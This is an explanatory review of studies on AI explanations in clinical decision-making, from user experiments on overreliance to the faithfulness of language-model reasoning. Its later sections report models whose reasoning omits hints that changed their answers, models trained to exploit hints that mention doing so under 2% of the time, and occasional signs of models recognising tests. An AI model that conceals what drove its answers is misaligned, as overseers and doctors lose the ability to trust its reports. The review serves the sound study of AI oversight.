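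The participants were laypeople using a simple formula, and a doctor who understands the features may be harder to distract. The researchers also used the formula to predict where the model would go wrong, and they invented the apartment to fit that prediction. Similarly, the developers of the pneumonia model found the asthma rule by reading the model rather than waiting for a doctor to question it. Having experts examine a readable model before use may therefore prevent more errors than relying on every user to examine it for every case.

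Buçinca and colleagues asked whether people would catch more errors if the program made them think first. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, giving the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour as its explanation. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the most important ingredient and suggested replacing the wrong one.

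Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs that Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions. These participants had to choose an answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table combines these three designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Forced to think first |
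|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away almost never found the right ingredient, while about half of those who saw no suggestion did. The forcing designs made up less than half of this difference. They also didn't significantly improve accuracy over all the meals, presumably because people who had to think first rejected some correct suggestions too. Doctors might accept this trade-off if following a wrong prediction is sufficiently worse than ignoring a right one.

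The experiment shows that people can ignore a very easy check. The ingredients the AI recognised were listed beside the picture, so anyone who compared the two could have seen that one was missing. The experiment doesn't show that the explanations caused the errors, because everyone who had the AI's help could also see its explanations. Testing that would have required a group that saw only the suggestions, like the one in the hospital study.

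Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes with the designs they trusted and preferred. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly helped people who enjoy mental effort with the complete task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, but it did not significantly help those who enjoy it less. A hospital that chose the design its staff liked best could easily end up with the one that leads them to miss the most AI errors.

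Some newer medical studies measure this kind of error directly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which physicians interviewed simulated patients. One outcome is how often a physician's diagnosis agreed with an incorrect AI suggestion. The study mainly tests whether AI assistance improves diagnosis, not whether explanations do, but the same measure would also work for studying explanations.

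### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Explanations are most likely to help when a user can check them faster than she can do the task herself. In a crossword, for example, it can take ten minutes to find a word and two seconds to confirm that it fits. Similarly, an explanation that lets a doctor quickly confirm or reject a prediction would be useful even if she could have reached the diagnosis without it.

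Heat maps often don't make a pneumonia prediction easier to check. If the map highlights part of a lung, the clinician still has to read the X-ray there and weigh it against the symptoms and laboratory results, which means making the diagnosis herself. A claim about the patient's record is much easier to check. For example, a doctor using AICare noticed that its summary listed a disease the patient didn't have.

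Sleep medicine provides a more promising case. Specialists look through a night's recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. This takes a long time, and specialists often disagree. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals did this work alone, with a black-box AI, and with a transparent version of the same AI. Each scored about twelve hours of recordings.

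The transparent version showed the AI's confidence and the threshold it used. For each suspected arousal, it also displayed the 60 seconds around the event and marked the parts of the signals that had contributed most to the prediction, so the specialist could check a short, specific stretch of the recording. The researchers had set the threshold to miss as few arousals as possible, which caused more false alarms, so rejecting wrong predictions was an essential part of the specialist's work.

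The professionals received the AI's help either from the start or only after scoring the recording themselves. When they used it afterwards to check their work, the transparent version improved their detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% more than the black box did. This is the strongest evidence here that explanations can help professionals with a real task. Seven of the eight professionals said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

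Eight people are too few to show how well this would work in other clinics. The transparent version also added several features, so the benefit may have come from the confidence scores rather than the marked signals. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations when people could already see the AI's confidence. The study also compared professionals with and without any AI, but it scored them against the same standard the AI had learned from, which favours anyone who follows the AI, whether or not it is right about the patient.

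Both the transparent version and the later check also made the work take longer, and most participants preferred to have help from the start, which was faster. Still, checking the explanations may have been a quicker way for these specialists to find their errors than scoring the whole night again.

Kraft and colleagues also mention two studies with more mixed implications. In one, radiologists became more accurate and more receptive to the AI when they saw explanations of the particular image instead of comparisons with typical cases. In the other, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experienced ones didn't benefit significantly. If this holds more widely, explanations might be more useful to a hospital in training than in its senior doctors' daily work, though newcomers are also less able to recognise a wrong explanation.

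In the sleep study, as in the apartment and meal experiments, people did better in at least one respect when they formed their own judgement before seeing the model's. A hospital could arrange this by hiding the prediction until the doctor has entered a provisional diagnosis. This would take extra time with every patient, including the majority for whom the model is right, so it makes most sense where a wrong diagnosis does serious harm and the doctor has a few minutes to spare.

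## Explanations written in sentences

A heat map can show a doctor where a classifier found something in an X-ray, but a written explanation can also describe what it found, such as a cloudy area at the base of the left lung that may be pneumonia. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of explanation and included many cases in which the prediction, the explanation or both were wrong.

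### Written and visual explanations of chest X-rays

The 85 participants were medical students and doctors, mostly from Britain and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each image, the program suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. For 20 images they saw only the suggestion, for 20 they also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, for 20 a written explanation, and for 20 both. The researchers presented the four conditions as different AI models, but the same network made all the suggestions. It was right on about 70% of the images, so each participant saw about six wrong suggestions in each condition.

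A second part of the network generated the sentences. It was trained on real radiology reports, so its sentences had a radiologist's tone and level of certainty. It took the image and the predicted finding as input, and generated a reason for that finding even when the patient didn't have it.

Three experienced radiologists decided which predictions were right and rated the medical correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. A prediction and its explanation can differ in correctness, since an explanation may accurately describe a cloudy area that isn't pneumonia, or support a correct diagnosis with a sign that isn't in the image. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a less correct and a more correct half, paired each half with right and wrong predictions, and named the four combinations by their expected effect on the reader.

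| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong prediction** | Revealing | Misleading |
| **Right prediction** | Confusing | Convincing |

Across all images, participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the prediction was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written explanations alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The effect was strongest for the misleading combination, where they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong prediction than if they saw no explanation. When the prediction was right but the explanation was poor, participants did better with written explanations than with the others, because they tended to agree with the prediction anyway. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with a written explanation, and 63.8% on average in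 the other conditions.

Kayser and colleagues conclude that written explanations cause overreliance. Across all wrong predictions, however, they report significant differences between written explanations and the two conditions with heat maps, but not between written explanations and no explanation.

Adding a heat map to the sentences helped if the explanation's quality matched the prediction's, as in the revealing and convincing combinations. Participants were then right about 84% of the time with both forms, 79% with the heat map alone, and 77% with sentences alone or no explanation. This advantage remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But in the other two combinations, people generally did better without an explanation. A doctor can't tell in advance which combination she is looking at, so a hospital that displayed both forms would get the overall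 result of no significant improvement.

Explanations would help a doctor more if they were visibly poor when the prediction was wrong. A faithful explanation might do this when the model relies on irrelevant evidence, because the doctor would see that evidence. A program that has learned to write like a radiologist is not especially likely to expose such a fault.

Participants liked the written explanations best, and 78% ranked them first or second of the four conditions. They ranked heat maps last and estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with sentences, although both used the same network. The sentences also took time to read, so participants spent 43 seconds on an image with a written explanation and 36 seconds on one without any.

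### When the classifier writes its own reasons

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can both classify a patient and explain the classification. Someone gives it the patient's record in words and asks whether her risk is high and why. The model generates both the answer and the reason as text.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) represents this with two functions:

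Y = f(X, U_Y) and Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

Here X is the input, Y the answer and Z the explanation. U_Y and U_Z stand for everything else that affects Y and Z respectively, such as tendencies the model acquired in training. The explanation depends on the input and the answer, but under these equations it need not include the factors that produced the answer.

Suppose a language model puts the example patient in the high-risk class only because of her BMI. After writing "high risk", it might add "because her glucose is high", since medical texts often link the two. That explanation would make medical sense but misstate the model's reason for the prediction. By contrast, Prospector's bars and even LIME's weights come from the classifier's own scores.

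Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The model processes this text as it produces the answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer but doesn't have to. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether individual steps were necessary for the answer. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% were. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through trial and error, 74 to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical exam questions.

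A step can be unnecessary without being false. If two steps independently support the answer, the model can still reach the answer when either one is removed. This is the same "1 OR 1" problem, with sentences in place of features.

### Hints that the explanation should mention

The usual test of a written explanation changes the input and compares the results:

1. The researcher asks a question and records the answer.
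2. She adds or changes one thing and asks again.
3. If the answer changes, she checks whether the new explanation mentions what she changed.

In an early study reported in 2023, Turpin and colleagues added clues to the prompt, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the clues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the clues.

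In a 2025 study, the AI company Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers put six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

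Young repeated this test on 12 models with published weights. He used 498 questions and always hinted at a wrong answer. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The table shows the figures for five kinds of hint. The sixth, which moved the hinted answer to first place in the list, rarely had any influence.

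| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

The low figure for the professor's hint matters for medical users, because a doctor who mentions her own suspicion when she asks for a diagnosis is giving a similar hint. If the model agrees and lists only symptoms as its reasons, she may think she has an independent second opinion.

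These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. They come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning actually relied on the hint. Young's other method, which first searched for telltale phrases and used a panel of models only for the remaining cases, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint, presumably because many explanations mentioned the professor without presenting that as a reason. DeepSeek-R1's result was 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's. He suggests that the difference comes from his more obvious hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so it isn't good evidence of progress.

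Young also searched the models' reasoning and their final answers separately for words that referred to the hint. He found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. But he told them to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for an explanation, so many may just have replied briefly. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer can miss an influence mentioned in the reasoning.

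*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a more basic objection to such tests, which is that some of the changes researchers attribute to a hint may be accidental. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and even removing a comma can change its answer. If the hint had no effect, an explanation that leaves it out is correct. Young reduced this risk by choosing the least random setting, but asked each question only once without a hint. Asking several times would have shown how often models switch to the hinted answer by chance.

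*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Excluding passages where a model credited its sources, the reasoning for opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning for matching answers. Accidental changes of answer don't explain this result. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. If nearly the same text leads to both answers, a reader can't use it to learn why the model chose one of them.

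### Using explanations to predict answers about other patients

Hints are artificial, and a model that always mentions them might still misdescribe how it uses a patient's age. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested explanations on ordinary cases. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers about similar cases. For example, if a model says that a patient's age points to heart disease, it should be less likely to diagnose heart disease in a younger but otherwise identical patient.

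They asked 18 models yes/no questions from seven data sets, including heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. Five other language models then tried to predict each model's answer about a second person, first without its explanation of the original case and then with it. The second person came from the same data set and differed in at most two features, so the test avoided the impossible patients that Prospector can create. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

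(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are 70% correct without the explanation and 79% correct with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%. They helped most with the diabetes questions, at 43% on average, and least with moral dilemmas, at 6%. Perfect scores weren't possible, because the models' own answers varied from run to run. For the two models Mayne and colleagues checked, the highest possible scores were about 78% and 91%, and both models' explanations scored about 35%.

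Much of this benefit doesn't depend on a model's self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so about nine tenths of the benefit remained. They emphasise that a model's own explanation did better in all five model families, which suggests some self-knowledge. It matters just as much to a user that most of the useful information was a sensible reason that another model could have given.

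The explanations could also do harm, leading all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5 to 15% of cases. The rate was about 15% for the smallest models and about 7% for the leading ones. With breast cancer, explanations were 1.8 times as likely to mislead in this way when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. A doctor comparing treatments would be interested in this kind of difference.

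Explanations that make a specific claim about the model are easier to check. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models rewrote inputs to change their own answers, and the researchers ran the rewritten inputs to check whether the answers changed. The success rate was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling of model size. The benefit of size was less clear in the other tests. Young found almost no relationship between size and acknowledging hints, and Mayne and colleagues found improvement with size in some model families but not among the leading commercial models.

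Models that read both images and text tend to underestimate how much they depend on each. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compared how much models predicted their answers would change if an input were missing with how much the answers actually changed. With four alternative wordings of the question, the actual change was larger than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and smaller in 4. One of these wordings left out a remark that it was normal for the answer to stay the same, and this roughly tripled the predicted change on one data set. If a doctor asks a model whether it used the X-ray, the answer may therefore depend on how she words the question.

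Users can check a model's written explanation of a chest X-ray by withholding all or part of the image. *CheXthought* (2026) describes tests in which models have to interpret an X-ray they haven't received, or one with a black patch over the diseased area. If a model still reports the disease, its description of that area can't have come from the image. When only that area is covered, the diagnosis might still be a reasonable inference from the rest of the image.

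A model's statements about its own confidence need similar checks. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that describing a situation differently could change these statements even though the model's state, as measured by how it functioned, stayed the same.

### Physicians and a model that looks things up

An agentic model uses tools such as a literature search or a clinical calculator while it works on a question. If it shows the results, a doctor can check a guideline instead of taking the model's reasoning on trust. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a 24-year-old woman with asthma and a very fast heartbeat. Without tools, OpenAI's o3 recommended adenosine, the standard treatment. With tools, it found a warning that adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways of people with asthma,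 and recommended verapamil instead.

Three physicians assessed answers to 315 cases with images, taken from medical exams and similar sources. They first compared o3's reasoning with and without tools, and preferred the version with tools in 84% of cases. They then ranked the final answers of both versions and of GPT-4o, an older model, by how willing they would be to adopt them. The version with tools came first in 49% of cases. The reason the physicians most often gave in their notes for trusting its reasoning was that it cited literature and guidelines.

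These are measures of trust. To measure reliance, Yan and colleagues compared the physicians' rankings with the correct answers. They counted ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance, and not ranking a correct answer first as aversion.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ranked first | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Correct answers not ranked first | 4.6% | 52.9% |

The researchers conclude that the tools significantly reduced these errors. But the physicians had to rank exactly one answer first in every case. If all three models were wrong, a wrong answer had to come first, even if the physician would have rejected all three. If both versions of o3 were right, at least one of them had to count as a case of aversion. The large difference in the second row may therefore mainly reflect physicians' preference for the version with tools when both were correct. The difference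 in the first row is small.

The study doesn't measure appropriate reliance, because the physicians never made their own diagnoses for the model to improve or worsen, but it does give a reason for caution. Physicians ranked 154 answers from the version with tools first, and 49 of these (32%) were wrong. A program counted an answer as correct if it included the right solution among up to five suggestions. Even by this generous standard, o3 with tools was right in only 35% of cases. The researchers collected the answers in June 2025, so this figure is weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

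Mattioli and Pelillo argue that trust in medicine has to be justified, and that plausible but unfaithful explanations can create misplaced confidence. A visible search result helps justify trust because the doctor can read the guideline herself, but it doesn't show why the model searched for that guideline or how much it affected the answer. In 30% of the cases where physicians rejected the reasoning of o3 with tools, the model had found relevant literature but misapplied it.

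### Explaining highly capable systems

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questioned whether black-box methods such as LIME and the gradients of Baehrens and colleagues would scale. They were looking for ways to help a person judge the work of an advanced system. In their example, a program that writes novels might copy from existing books, and even a much more intelligent reader could fail to notice, because some kinds of cheating are easier to do than to detect.

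Taylor and colleagues discussed a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that a system should produce a report along with its work. A program that writes novels, for example, could list the books it had borrowed from. Training would have to reward informative reports even when they lowered the novel's rating. Taylor and colleagues considered it unclear what such reports should contain, since nobody can list every kind of misconduct in advance.

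A language model's explanation resembles such a report, and the hint tests check whether it mentions the hints the model used. In Young's study, the reasoning left out about a fifth of the influential hints from an answer key obtained without permission. The Anthropic study is more worrying. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to use them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Training for good results alone evidently doesn't produce the informative reports that Christiano had in mind.

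Written reasoning can still be useful for oversight. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can reveal dangerous behaviour even when it doesn't match the model's computation exactly. A reader who finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning learns something important, even if the text leaves out much else. She learns much less when she finds nothing wrong.

Black-box testing has scaled to more capable models. Mayne and colleagues used only inputs and outputs to test leading models far more capable than the classifiers of 2016. But their score is an average, and they acknowledge that it may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees strong enough to rule out significant mistakes. Mayne and colleagues also don't know whether their results would hold for a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning, and they occasionally saw signs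 that a model recognised it was being tested.

How easily a user can check a written explanation depends on the kind of task as well as the model's ability. If a language model predicts a patient's risk from eight measurements, a doctor can change one measurement and ask again, however capable the model is. A novel or a long treatment plan has no short list of features to change, and Mayne and colleagues describe extending their test to such free text as an open problem.
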